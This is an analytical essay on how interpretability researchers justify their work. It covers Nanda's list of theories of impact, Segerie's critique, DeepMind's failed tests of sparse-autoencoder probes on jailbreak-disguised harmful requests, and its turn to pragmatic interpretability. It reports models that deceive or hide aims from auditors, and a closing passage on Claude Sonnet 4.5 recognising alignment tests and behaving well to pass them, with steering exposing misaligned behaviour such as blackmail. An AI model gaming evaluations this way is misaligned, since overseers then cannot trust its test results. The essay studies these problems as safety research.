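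Some good projects serve several purposes. DeepMind's interpretability team advises researchers doing exploratory work to start in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable from several points of view. One of its examples is deception in models already in use. Studying it could teach researchers how to build lie detectors, audit models or correct the behaviour. A researcher who follows this advice can honestly list several pathways to impact. The team excludes very small language models from such settings and wants a more convincing case for projects on them, because their quirks may not carry over to advanced systems.

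The other weak sign is the lack of a baseline. An author who wants her method to matter has little reason to look for a simple alternative that might match it. Careful people face this temptation too. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes researchers who "really wanted SAEs to win" and were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for several uses that had looked promising, including detecting poor-quality data.

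A new problem may have no rival method to compare with, but researchers can sometimes build a test with a known answer instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of them. A principled objection to baselines, made in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, is that judging interpretability against methods that don't try to explain the model selects for work that improves the metric, whether or not it produces any understanding. This is a good defence for an author whose stated aim is understanding, but not for one who promised a better detector.

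### Four tests to run

The questions above depend on the author's answers, and a fluent author will have good ones. Some checks depend less on fluency.

*Would the same paragraph fit a different project?* To find out, a researcher can delete the name of her method from the paragraph justifying her project and give it to a colleague along with short descriptions of five projects, including hers. If the colleague can only guess which project it belongs to, the paragraph can't have been her reason for choosing this project over the other four, though it may still explain why she chose the field. The sentence about how language models represent concepts would fit most interpretability projects.

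Before running an experiment, the researcher should write down which result would end the work, date the note and give a copy to someone else. A funder can also withhold the second half of the money if that result occurs. Choosing the result takes care when a project searches for something dangerous inside a model. *Impact stories for model internals* points out that finding a dangerous capability is valuable even if the method was crude, whereas failing to find one proves little unless the search was extremely thorough. Unless the researcher says beforehand how thorough the search will be, they can always explain an empty result by saying that the method needs more work.

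One test is whether anyone has said they would use the result. *Are you working on a research agenda?*, a guide from the charity trainers at Charity Entrepreneurship, recommends listing the decision-makers and weighting each by the resources they control and the chance that research will influence them. The researcher then asks the decision-makers what they need to know before showing them any ideas of her own. They rate her questions only after that, partly by how much an answer could change their views. The order matters because someone looking at a finished proposal can call it useful out of politeness. An offer of data, or a commitment to act if a number exceeds a certain level, is better evidence than a compliment.

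A commenter on the guide who had spent time on evidence-based policy thought that tailoring research to decision-makers was generally overrated and that foundational work often has its effect indirectly. That may well be right, so failing this test isn't enough reason to reject a proposal. But readers should reject the claim that a particular company will use the result if nobody there has said so.

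One test is whether the simplest method does as well. DeepMind's team suggests spending a few days on prompting, probes and steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour) before trying anything elaborate. Ideally, someone who would be pleased to see the baseline win should build it, because a researcher who has spent a year on an autoencoder is unlikely to tune the probe as carefully.

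### DeepMind's procedure

These tests suit a project with a stated goal. For exploratory work, the DeepMind team recommends a procedure that postpones the goal without abandoning it:

1. Choose a robustly useful setting.
2. Set an end date before starting. Internally, the team aims to get a good signal within two weeks on whether a direction is working, but it allows longer where experiments are slow or expensive.
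3. Follow curiosity until that date, stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is and whether the work has wandered into a rabbit hole.
4. On the date, look for a proxy task that would show whether the insight is real, ideally after talking to someone outside the project.
5. If no task turns up, move on. Anyone who wants to continue should set a second end date, and should do so only once.

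Step 4 includes an outsider because people inside a project find it hard to see that it has stalled. Allowing only one extension limits the damage if they persuade the outsider too. Elsewhere the team is more relaxed about the limit, saying researchers may treat it as a check-in and carry on if they see progress, as long as they consciously decide to.

The team considers a proxy task good if success would really make the researcher believe she was closer to the final goal. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a badly designed task and miss every strategic lie. The team also wants validation to rely on more than interpretability concepts. The claim that a feature has causal effects and looks as if it represents awareness of being tested is weaker evidence than the claim that steering with a vector made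 from test-related prompts changes how often the model blackmails people. Someone who has never heard of features can check the second claim.

One of the team's examples shows how a proxy task chosen after the insight differs from a rationalization. Two researchers compared a reasoning model, which works through problems at length before answering, with the base model it was trained from. The models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to reconsider. The researchers suspected that the base model could already backtrack but mainly failed to do so at the right times. They thought of a test only after forming this hypothesis. The base model wrote the text, and the reasoning model only signaled when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

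The researchers didn't know the result when they chose the test, and it would have counted against their idea if the hybrid had performed no better than the base model. Someone who is rationalizing stops once the story sounds right. This difference disappears if researchers pick a task because they already know they will pass it. The DeepMind team is aware of this problem in another example, where a feature seemed to track whether a model recognised a person or place, and steering with it changed how often the model said it didn't know. The team notes that there are many ways to find a vector with that effect, but it took this one seriously because the search that found it made no reference to refusing to answer.

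Passing such a test shows that an insight is true, but not that it is important. In the "Wait" example, the team argues that the setting was already important, so the task only had to test the insight. The case for impact therefore depends almost entirely on step 1. If a researcher picked her setting because she liked it and then found reasons to call it robustly useful, the later steps won't reveal the rationalization.

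### A statement rewritten

Suppose a funder receives this proposal from a small team:

> We will train sparse autoencoders on an open-weight chat model and improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. Better features will help us better understand how models represent concepts. This understanding is a foundation for many approaches to AI safety, including oversight, auditing and misuse monitoring.

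The last two sentences would fit almost any interpretability project. They don't name a question or a decision-maker, and the three approaches at the end all depend on the premise that better scores bring more useful features. The proposal's only baseline is earlier autoencoders. Its target, reconstruction error, is measurable, but no level of error would count as evidence against the project. DeepMind's team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, found it unclear what a lower but nonzero error meant for what SAEs could do.

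None of this proves that the team is rationalizing, because it may have had a 60-word limit. The funder calls the team, which admits that it likes autoencoders and already has the code, and says it thinks monitoring is the most promising use. The funder then sends the team to Maren Holt, who runs misuse monitoring at a company that hosts chat models.

Holt doesn't care about reconstruction error. She uses a linear probe to flag harmful requests and doubts that the team can improve on it. She has read the work of Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, DeepMind researchers who tested SAEs on this problem. They wanted a task that was objectively measurable, that other people cared about and that might favour SAEs, so they chose recognising harmful requests disguised with unfamiliar tricks. Their linear probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 99.9 percent of the time, and probes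 built from a few SAE features did worse.

Her worry is that her own probe may have learned the wrong thing from its training data. Here SAEs have some record of helping. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking at punctuation. But Kantamneni and colleagues managed to find such cues without an SAE, by reading the texts to which a linear probe responded most strongly. That gives the team a baseline, and two weeks later it submits a new statement:

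> Maren Holt's group needs to find misleading cues in its training data before its probe learns them. We will prepare 100 small datasets and hide one cue in each. Two reviewers will search each dataset for ten minutes, one using SAE features and the other reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest. The reviewers will switch methods halfway through. We will send Holt the results by 30 June 2027. If the SAE searches find at least 20 more cues than the probe searches, she will add SAE features to her data checks in July. If not, we will end the project.

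Holt arrived at the figure of 20 by working out how many extra cues would justify running an autoencoder. A lead of 20 is also large enough to be convincing, because it would arise by luck in fewer than one trial in 100 if the two methods were equally good.

Suppose the SAE searches find 71 cues and the baseline finds 48. The team has to hold Holt to her promise and then check whether the features also help with her real data, where the cues may be subtler than the ones the team planted. If she thanks them and changes nothing, the last step of the pathway has failed, and the team should report that in its next proposal.

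If the score is instead 55 to 48, the team cancels its remaining training runs, publishes the comparison and tells Holt to keep reading the probe's highest-scoring texts. The team will be tempted to continue because of the lead of seven, and someone will suggest that a better autoencoder would have led by 20. That could be true. Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws in SAEs from fixable ones, and warned that a single failure may only mean that the task was a bad match. The team can still believe in autoencoders without spending any more of this grant on them. To try again, it must write a new statement with a new date and include the earlier score of 55.

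The rewrite dropped the goal of reducing reconstruction error, so it changed the project as well as the wording. It didn't change the team's motives. They started with a tool they liked and looked for a use for it. Smith and colleagues described a similar approach when they wrote, "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail". Someone exaggerating the project's purpose could also have written the second statement while secretly planning to ignore the result, but Holt will have the numbers by the end of June and can then check whether the team acts on them.

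### How reliable are the signs?

Nobody appears to have measured how well any of these signs identifies rationalization in research statements. The reasons to trust them come from thinking about what a rationalizer would write, with some support from the experiments on religion and politics. To measure this, someone would have to collect statements at the start of many projects, have readers mark the signs, wait for pathways to fail, and record which projects changed.

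Until someone measures how well each sign predicts rationalization, a reader should assume that each is weak. Suppose that half of all statements are rationalizations, and that 60 percent of those name no decision-maker, compared with 40 percent of the rest. A missing decision-maker would then raise the probability of rationalization from 50 percent to 60. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to 69 percent if the two were independent, but they rarely are. A researcher who writes vaguely because she is new will tend to leave out the decision-maker, the question and the stopping point together.

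The signs would also become less reliable if funders began to score them, because an applicant can add a decision-maker's name in one sentence. The tests would remain more reliable, because passing them requires a commitment from somebody else or a result that the applicant can't know when she applies.

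## What did interpretability researchers say their work was for?

Neel Nanda gave the fullest early answer in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), written while he was already doing interpretability research at Anthropic. It collects 19 arguments he had heard for how mechanistic interpretability could reduce existential risk. Nanda wrote it in one to three hours and described the contents as scattered, early-stage thoughts. Several of the arguments came from Evan Hubinger's account of the views of Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field.

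Nanda also ran a small discussion group that rated each argument out of 10. The table sorts the arguments by what interpretability would help with and shows how the group ranked each one.

| What it would help with | Arguments, with their rank |
|---|---|
| Research | Speeding up alignment research in general (1); finding evidence for or against theories of how AI could go wrong (4); predicting future systems (7); forecasting sudden jumps (11) |
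| Checking models | Auditing for deception (2); auditing a trained model (3); noticing problems during training (6); abandoning bad training runs early (10) |
| Improving training | Overseeing a model as it is repeatedly improved (5); better human feedback (8); building interpretability tools into the training objective (13) |
| Using AI differently | Getting trusted AIs to interpret stronger ones (9); learning from a model without deploying it (17) |
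| Changing what other people do | Norms for developers (12); two shifts in the culture of machine learning (14 and 16); regulation (18); cooperation between developers (19) |
| Nothing in particular | Understanding is bound to help (15) |

Nanda warned that these were off-the-cuff ratings that participants might not stand by, but all five arguments about norms, culture, regulation and cooperation came 12th or lower. The group preferred uses that researchers and developers could carry out themselves, although Nanda thought that the evidence ranked fourth might also persuade sceptics or help to coordinate a slowdown.

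In the argument ranked 15th, Nanda asks, "Idk man, do we even need a theory of impact?" and in what world understanding how black-box systems work wouldn't help. A commenter describes one where that understanding speeds up AI capabilities more than it improves safety.

The forum curator who promoted the list had long vaguely felt that interpretability should help somehow, but had found it surprisingly hard to explain how. This would be expected if belief in the field's usefulness came before the arguments for it. But a vague feeling can be correct, and the curator didn't mention choosing any research because of it.

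### Which arguments could turn out wrong?

The argument for auditing a trained model shows few of the signs of rationalization, since it identifies a decision and who would make it. After training a system, its developer checks it for misalignment, meaning aims the developer didn't intend, and deploys it only if confident that it is safe. *How interpretability can be impactful* (2022), which elaborates on many of Nanda's arguments, also describes what the auditor would have to understand. Any part of a model could be the source of misalignment, so a foolproof audit has to cover all of it. Looking only for deception might be easier if models are modular, because the auditor could focus on the modules where deception could arise. But a model that isn't deceptive yet could pass this narrower check and become deceptive after deployment, when it meets new data.

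The audit also has to be nearly perfect if the model is already deceptive, since such a model may expect an audit and try to hide its deception. The tools can be less reliable if researchers use them throughout training, because they could catch deception before the model learns to conceal it. Researchers can test this by training a model to have a hidden aim and giving it to auditors who don't know the aim. If the auditors repeatedly fail to find it, that weakens the argument.

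Nanda reports that auditing was the most controversial of the highly rated arguments. Nanda was more optimistic about it than the rest of the group because a model gets no feedback about how its thoughts are represented. Nanda compared the model to a person whose mind is being read by sophisticated aliens, and who would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts without being noticed. Others replied that a model might learn not to think about its deception at all, just as a person might habitually act on earlier plans without reconsidering them. They preferred to use interpretability tools during training, to steer it away from deceptive models before any appeared. Nanda expected training against a tool to break it. A commenter thought Nanda's comparison was backwards, since an advanced AI would be more like an adult whose mind five-year-olds were trying to read.

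The first of Nanda's two cultural shifts is too vague for such a precise disagreement. The idea is that if machine learning as a field moves towards understanding models better, this may help people understand failures and how to avoid them. It includes no decision-maker except the field, and it doesn't specify which failures people would understand. If ten years passed without any such benefit, a defender could say that the culture had not shifted far enough. The idea may well be true, but it could have justified any interpretability project, so it can hardly have helped anyone choose between them.

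The group's favourite, speeding up alignment research, falls between these two. It addresses a fairly clear question, why a model gave a misaligned response, and the people who would act on the answer are other alignment researchers. One could test it by giving interpretability tools to half of a group of researchers and timing how long everyone took to diagnose a fault, but Nanda's entry doesn't propose any comparison. Faster alignment research lowers risk only if that research produces useful results, so this theory leaves the main question open.

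One proposed use of interpretability is to learn from a model without deploying it, which Nanda calls "microscope AI". Developers would train a model purely to make predictions, read what it had learned, and use the knowledge themselves. The idea is easy to refute, since developers might refuse to give up AI systems that act on their own, or people might read the model and learn nothing new. According to *How interpretability can be impactful*, even Olah thought microscope AI was unlikely to be competitive and valued it as a long shot. The group ranked it 17th.

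The group ranked an argument that is hard to refute first and one that is easy to refute near the bottom. A broad claim is more likely to be true than a narrow one, and people rating arguments out of 10 will take that into account, so the ranking doesn't show that the group was rationalizing. But a high rating was a poor guide to whether researchers could use an argument to decide what to do next or when to stop.

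### Does the job require looking inside?

In the summer of 2023, the organiser of a session at the Alignment Workshop for AI Researchers ran an exercise inspired by Nanda's list. Participants picked the purposes that excited them most and discussed what success and failure would look like. *Impact stories for model internals*, which describes the exercise, recommends asking of each purpose how much people need to understand, how much of the model they have to explain, and whether they need access to the model's internals at all or could use another method.

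Researchers gave very different answers. One purpose was to find out whether a model makes plans, which would probably require human understanding. Another was to find inputs that make a model misbehave, which might not require it, because researchers could train a second model to search for them. Another was to detect when a model reaches an answer by an unusual internal route. A developer could flag such an answer for inspection without knowing what the usual route or the unusual one involves. Because of cases like these, the organiser wrote about "model internals" instead of "interpretability", which implies that somebody interprets them.

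Some purposes don't require looking inside the model either. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour can write a different prompt or train it further. To find out whether a model could manipulate people, a developer can train a copy to be manipulative and measure how well it does. The organiser still saw possible advantages in using internals, such as making it harder for a model to hide something from an auditor who can observe more of it. But anyone who answered the third question honestly had to consider a baseline, which Nanda's list had not required.

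The organiser wanted to help the participants, many of them already enthusiasts, work out what they were aiming for and why. The participants favoured auditing, making models forget things, detecting unusual internal routes, extracting knowledge that a model doesn't report, and general scientific understanding. The organiser was surprised by how much their motives varied. People who share an interest in a method but disagree about its purpose may have chosen the method first, or they may have reached it from different problems, as biologists and geologists both use microscopes.

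### Segerie's objections and the replies

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 essay against interpretability's theories of impact began as a critique of Nanda's list. Its most general objection is that anything one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. At the time, people audited language models by talking to them, and interpretability had not helped anyone find the prompts that got GPT models past their safeguards. The image generator Stable Diffusion filtered its output by measuring how close each picture was to a list of taboo concepts, which required no insight into how the generator worked. Segerie expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a language model being deceptive, it would probably have done so through ordinary prompting.

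Segerie had quoted Hubinger on how hard it is to catch deception with interpretability, and Hubinger replied that it was even harder with other methods. Segerie hoped that overseers could read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Hubinger pointed out that a model doesn't have to write down its deception in a form they can read. He also thought that good safety evaluations would probably need interpretability, which would matter a great deal if governments came to rely on evaluations. Segerie's examples were about existing models, most of which weren't deceptive, while Hubinger was worried about future models that would be. Segerie could therefore have been right about the best tool in 2023 but wrong about where research should go.

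The tools also improved after Segerie wrote that interpretability was nowhere near the level needed to detect deception. In 2025 a commenter replied that the claim had been true when it was written but no longer was, and cited an OpenAI study of a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on tasks. The model showed no misalignment on the study's main behavioural measure, but a sparse autoencoder feature associated with a toxic persona was more active than in the original model, a warning sign that the behavioural measure had missed. However, the researchers already knew that this model cheated, so they had an easier job than an auditor who doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

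Segerie also complained that interpretability researchers pursue too many aims at once, when it would be better to work on each separately. This is a little unfair to Nanda's list, which collected other people's arguments and was not a plan for one project. But the aims do conflict. *How interpretability can be impactful* explains that if developers use a tool in training, a deceptive model can learn about it and get better at evading it, which makes the tool less reliable for a final audit. A team that cites both uses to justify its work has to decide which one it is building for.

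Segerie also objected that interpretability usually explains a phenomenon only after someone has discovered it by other means. Nanda's argument about predicting future systems had cited induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern. Their appearance shows that a model can gain an ability suddenly during training. Segerie replied that researchers had noticed the sudden gain by measuring the model's errors and asking it to copy random sequences, and had used interpretability to find that the gain coincided with the appearance of the heads. Similarly, researchers observed "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to solve new ones, before they looked inside the network for an explanation.

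A commenter answered that nobody claimed the interpretability of 2023 could predict the future, only that a more advanced version might. This is a reasonable defence of the aim, but it means abandoning induction heads as an example, because if they didn't help anyone predict anything, they can't show that interpretability will.

One Google DeepMind researcher offered a different justification, that interpretability would create new capabilities that other safety techniques could build on. For example, if people could check a model's internal reasoning as it answered a question, AI debaters could criticise each other's reasoning as well as their stated arguments. The researcher admitted that it was unclear how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination, and was also keen on applying interpretability to practical tasks, because someone who doesn't really understand what is going on will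 fail at them.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, by a writer called Dmitry, is the most systematic reply. It restates the case against the field as three general criticisms. The first is that an AI could in principle hide its thoughts so well that no tool would find them. Dmitry accepts this but doubts that ordinary training produces such systems. Similarly, engineers have verified some large real programs, even though no method can prove things about every possible program.

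The second criticism is that completely explaining a model would take an impossible amount of work. Dmitry accepts this too, but thinks a complete explanation may not be necessary. An engineer can work out whether a bridge is stable without tracking the crystals in its steel, because the crystals affect it only through a few large-scale properties such as strain. If neural networks are organised in a similar way, deception would be a large-scale behaviour. Perhaps only a few such behaviours are active as a model produces each word, and a developer could check them with little work.

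The remaining criticism is that interpretability is progressing too slowly to be ready in time. Dmitry finds this criticism the most convincing, and agrees that very strange and powerful AI will probably arrive before interpretability is ready. But he compares the field to physics in the early twentieth century, when researchers had many new ways to probe atoms and didn't yet know which of their findings were fundamental.

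Dmitry doesn't consider any of these stories more than 50 percent likely, and says they only have to be plausible, because they are meant to refute the claim that interpretability almost never helps. They do that fairly well. But plausible stories are easy to produce, so they can't show how many people should work on interpretability, and Dmitry doesn't claim that it matters more than testing models from the outside or than political coordination. Segerie and Dmitry roughly agree that some researchers should probably work on interpretability. Segerie's practical complaint was that too many newcomers were choosing it, and Dmitry allows that the community may have overinvested in certain kinds.

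### Understanding as the purpose

When critics attacked particular uses of interpretability, some defenders appealed instead to the value of understanding neural networks. Richard Ngo thought this was reason enough to recommend the field. Stephen Casper, a critic of interpretability research, saw a "motte and bailey" in arguments like this, in which someone makes an ambitious claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. Casper agreed that understanding neural networks better would be great, but thought that most current research was not achieving this in a way that looked useful for safety any time soon. Another commenter accused Ngo of equivocating, arguing that a few facts about what happens inside a network are crucial to its safety and many more are irrelevant.

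The best answer to such criticism came from a commenter who was not optimistic about fully understanding models, about microscope AI or about finding a "deception neuron". The commenter thought that current models were probably not secretly working against their developers, but that people disagreed about why. Each explanation implies a different plan for keeping future models safe. Outside tests can usually check only explanations that somebody has already proposed, which may all be slightly wrong, but looking inside a model might reveal one that nobody has thought of.

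It is also possible to measure how much researchers have understood. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from late 2023, the participants discuss a score for explanations of a single component. Researchers measure the model's loss, which is its error in predicting text, under three conditions. L₁ is the loss with the component working normally, L₂ is the loss when they replace its output with an average value, and L₃ is the loss when they replace its output with whatever the explanation predicts. The share explained is

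(L₂ − L₃) / (L₂ − L₁)

An explanation scores 100 percent if it works as well as the real component, and zero if it is no better than the average.

By this measure, some famous explanations were far from complete. The participants estimated that describing induction heads as continuing repeated patterns would explain about 10 to 20 percent of what they do. Researchers had done better with a component of GPT-2 Small, a language model, that makes the model less likely to copy words from earlier in the text. A loose description explained 77 percent of what the component does, and a more specific one explained 30 to 40 percent. One participant doubted that a neuron active on French text is necessarily a "French neuron", because it might be doing something nobody understands that happens to be needed only in French.

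The participants disagreed about how high the score has to be. One argued for about 99 percent. By a rough calculation, GPT-3.5 achieves about 98 percent of GPT-4's improvement in predicting text over a crude model based only on how common words and pairs of words are. An explanation that covers 90 percent of GPT-4 might therefore cover only things that weaker and less dangerous models can also do. Another participant found this compelling but replied that the important differences probably come from a few places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong. If researchers knew where to look, they could explain those places and learn what matters with a much lower overall score.

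The sceptical side of the dialogue didn't insist on back-chaining. One sceptic thought it fine, and maybe great, for many interpretability researchers not to worry about a theory of change at all, as long as some people in the field did. The sceptic worried about research that had neither a clear argument that it would eventually be useful nor some contact with reality, such as steadily improving performance on a task. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a stricter standard, that an insight should make concrete decisions possible outside interpretability research. Even an explanation of GPT-2 Small that scored 100 percent could fail this standard if it didn't make such decisions possible.

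### What the list shows about motives

Nanda's list looks much more like an honest attempt at clarification than a sales pitch. Nanda said that forming clearer thoughts on the subject was important to an interpretability researcher. Nanda published the weak arguments with the strong ones and included one that begins "Idk man", which an author trying to impress a grant panel would have left out. Nanda also noted that some of the arguments overlapped, and asked readers for their own ratings and for anything missing.

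But the list can't show why Nanda or anyone else chose interpretability. In a later review of it, Nanda reported going back and forth on whether to think about theories of impact day to day or just do good science, but thought it better to have several in mind than to work backward carefully from a single fragile one. That is sensible if the arguments fail independently, but it also means refuting any one of them would change little. Nanda didn't say in the list what combination of failures would justify doing something else, though *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes Nanda's later turn to testable tasks on current models.

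At least one reader seems to have found the reasons for working on interpretability after choosing it. This reader was already learning interpretability in the hope of joining the field, and wrote that the list had "solidified" their understanding of how it might help. They also called the whole field a test of the list, and expected some of the arguments to fail.

There is a little direct testimony about how people chose their work. The DeepMind researcher who hoped for new capabilities usually didn't try very hard to work backwards from those hopes to current work, because it was too difficult to predict what years of further research would make possible. Someone who had run the ARENA training programme objected to Segerie's use of its final projects as evidence, since their main purpose was to teach engineering and teamwork. The organiser said many students had gravitated towards interpretability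 because they spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work in it, and because it seemed a good way to build their skills. Neither reason is on Nanda's list, which was meant to cover ways interpretability might help rather than reasons people take it up.

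## Did interpretability's justifications change as results came in?

Some justifications did change, and the best-documented case is Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda now leads. The team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, found early in 2025 that they performed worse than a much simpler method, and reduced its work on them. By December 2025 it had also given up the larger aim behind that work.

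### Better scores, little learned

An ideal SAE would turn any list of activations into a list of the concepts the model was using, with each concept clear and none missing. The DeepMind team hoped for something like this because it would make much other interpretability work easier. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who later debated the results with the team, thought many people had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes.

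Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check an SAE against. The team therefore measured how closely the rebuilt activations x̂ matched the originals x at a given level of sparsity. One common score of this kind is the share of variance explained,

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average of the activation lists and the sums run over many pieces of text. A perfect copy scores 100 percent. The team designed SAEs that did better on such measures, but Nanda said in a December 2025 talk that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. A perfect score seemed highly unrealistic, and the team couldn't say what a rise from, say, 70 to 75 percent would allow anyone to do.

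Later work confirmed the worry by showing that an SAE can get a respectable score while missing nearly all the features it is supposed to find. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data with known features and tested four SAE designs on it. Three of them explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

### The test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve grand purposes, they should already make something possible that was hard without them. A linear probe draws on every activation, so it can pick up misleading cues that happen to separate harmful from harmless requests in its training data. They predicted that a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features would be less prone to this and would work better on requests unlike those it was trained on.

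The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and 4,046 training examples. They disguised harmful requests with four "jailbreaks", texts meant to get a model past its safeguards. They also made harmless requests that looked harmful, for instance by quoting a dangerous request and asking only how many words it contained. Another 3,850 examples came from other sources and used two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

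In the table, a score of 1 means the probe always ranks a harmful request above a harmless one, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of request | Unfamiliar kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Failed to fit even the training data | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Close to perfect | Clearly below the linear probe |
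| Linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations | 0.0018 below the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

This was the opposite of the prediction, since the SAE probes did worst, relative to the linear probe, where they should have had an advantage. The bottom row helps explain why. Reading the rebuilt activations instead of the originals made almost no difference on familiar requests, but on unfamiliar ones the share of pairs the probe ranked wrongly rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. The part of the activations the SAE failed to rebuild evidently contained information the probe needed for unfamiliar requests. Reconstruction error doesn't show this, because it measures the size of the missing part regardless of what it contained.

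The team wondered whether it had treated the SAEs unfairly by not training them on the model's own side of real conversations. Further training on conversations closed about half the gap. The linear probe had also benefited from the SAEs, because the researchers had used SAE features to find and remove misleading cues from the data.

### What did the failure count against?

The researchers had good excuses for the result. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have lost, and in hindsight they were much less sure that an ideal SAE should have won. Their SAEs might also have been poor. A team determined to continue could have published these doubts as reasons to build a better autoencoder.

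Instead it cut the work back, mainly because this was one failure among several. Other groups had disappointing results using SAEs to make models forget information or to steer their behaviour, and most of the clear successes were on rather niche tasks. In the exchange with Marks, Nanda argued that if SAEs were so good, it shouldn't be this hard to find good uses for them.

This reverses the argument about nineteen attempts. One failure is weak evidence against a method if the task suited it badly. But if a useful technique would win on 40 percent of reasonable tasks, it would lose on five independent tasks in a row only about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵). Smith and colleagues said they would return to SAEs if they found a particularly important and tractable question, or if there were significant progress on the method's core faults. They speculated that the field had put somewhat too much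 into SAEs.

Marks thought the team was blaming the wrong thing, because even an SAE that missed nothing might not produce probes that generalise better. In Marks's view, the experiment had tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on only a few concepts. Marks also argued that when a method from outside interpretability beats an SAE, people should almost always lower their estimate of interpretability as a whole, because they have found one more task that doesn't need it. Marks counted linear probes as such a method when researchers use them only to classify and don't try to understand the direction they find.

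This objection matters because researchers can defend the general case for a field through any number of bad results by blaming each one on the current technique and moving on to the next. One researcher on the DeepMind project avoided this, writing in the same discussion that they had lost some confidence in interpretability more broadly and now worked mostly on evaluations and other uses of model internals. Nanda still thought the gap reflected badly on SAEs in particular, and asked for suggestions of better tasks.

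Marks had less to revise than the people who wanted a complete catalogue, because he had thought for some time that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. On that view, SAEs had always been just a fancy way of grouping activations, and Marks was content with that.

### Nanda on catching deception

Nanda's public statements about using interpretability to catch deceptive models span more than three years. In the 2022 longlist, Nanda was more optimistic than the rest of the discussion group about auditing models for deception. In a later review of the list, written after Segerie's 2023 critique, Nanda still held that interpretability could help in many ways and largely sided with Segerie's critics.

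In May 2025, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) scaled back the case for interpretability. Nanda expected that no current line of research, interpretability included, would produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, partly because interpretability tools miss things and progress is hard to measure without knowing what is going on inside a model. Nanda still considered interpretability worth funding as one layer of defence among several.

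In the post, Nanda also attributed the stronger claim's popularity to an "isolated demand for rigor". People saw, correctly, that a deceptive model could fool tests of its behaviour, and concluded that the reliable method must be to look inside the model, without asking whether that method would meet the same standard. A sincere researcher can make this mistake. If she already likes interpretability, she will easily accept the flaws of its rivals and may never ask how often her own tools miss things.

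Later in 2025, in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda described becoming "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, reported that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". By December, Nanda was calling it a "pretty narrow" theory of change to fully reverse-engineer a model in order to be sure that it contained no deception.

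The claim about reliability became much weaker, but Nanda still supported the field. In an interview passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda "no longer" thought that interpretability could guarantee a model wasn't deceptive, thought that nothing else could either, and didn't want anyone to conclude that investment should shrink massively.

The conclusion stayed the same after losing a leading premise. It may still be sound, because the case for funding a method depends on how it compares with the alternatives, and if no method offers a guarantee, several imperfect ones may be the best defence available. But "nothing else works either" would justify continuing with almost any method, so the argument also needs an estimate of how much interpretability adds to the other layers of defence, which requires a proper comparison with baselines. Nanda did acknowledge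 the change, with the words "no longer", unlike the student who switched from auditing to model editing.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would stop pursuing a near-complete account of how neural networks work. It would instead choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well and check its progress with proxy tasks. Its reasons were that AI models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly, and that the field's useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding. The team still couldn't rule out that the ambitious aim would succeed with more time and money.

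Its leading example came from another company. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. It could also tell when an AI had written the text, which ruled out most easy ways of making tests it wouldn't recognise.

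Anthropic's interpretability researchers changed the model's activations instead. They recorded its activations on a prompt saying that it was in a test and on another saying that it was talking to a real user. Subtracting one set from the other gives a direction v that roughly stands for "this is a test". While the model worked through the alignment scenarios, they replaced its activations a with

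a − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 percent. According to Nanda, the difference between a single pair of prompts was enough.

The 8 percent is a rough figure. Steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the tests, so the true rate in those scenarios could be higher. It could also be lower, if v contained something related to misalignment and the steering itself produced the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team didn't believe this had happened but thought researchers should check for it. The team also regarded current alignment tests as highly contrived, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour.

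The result is still good evidence that work on model internals can be useful. A company about to release a model had a test that no longer worked, and interpretability researchers partly repaired the test. The DeepMind team couldn't think of another method that it expected to do better.

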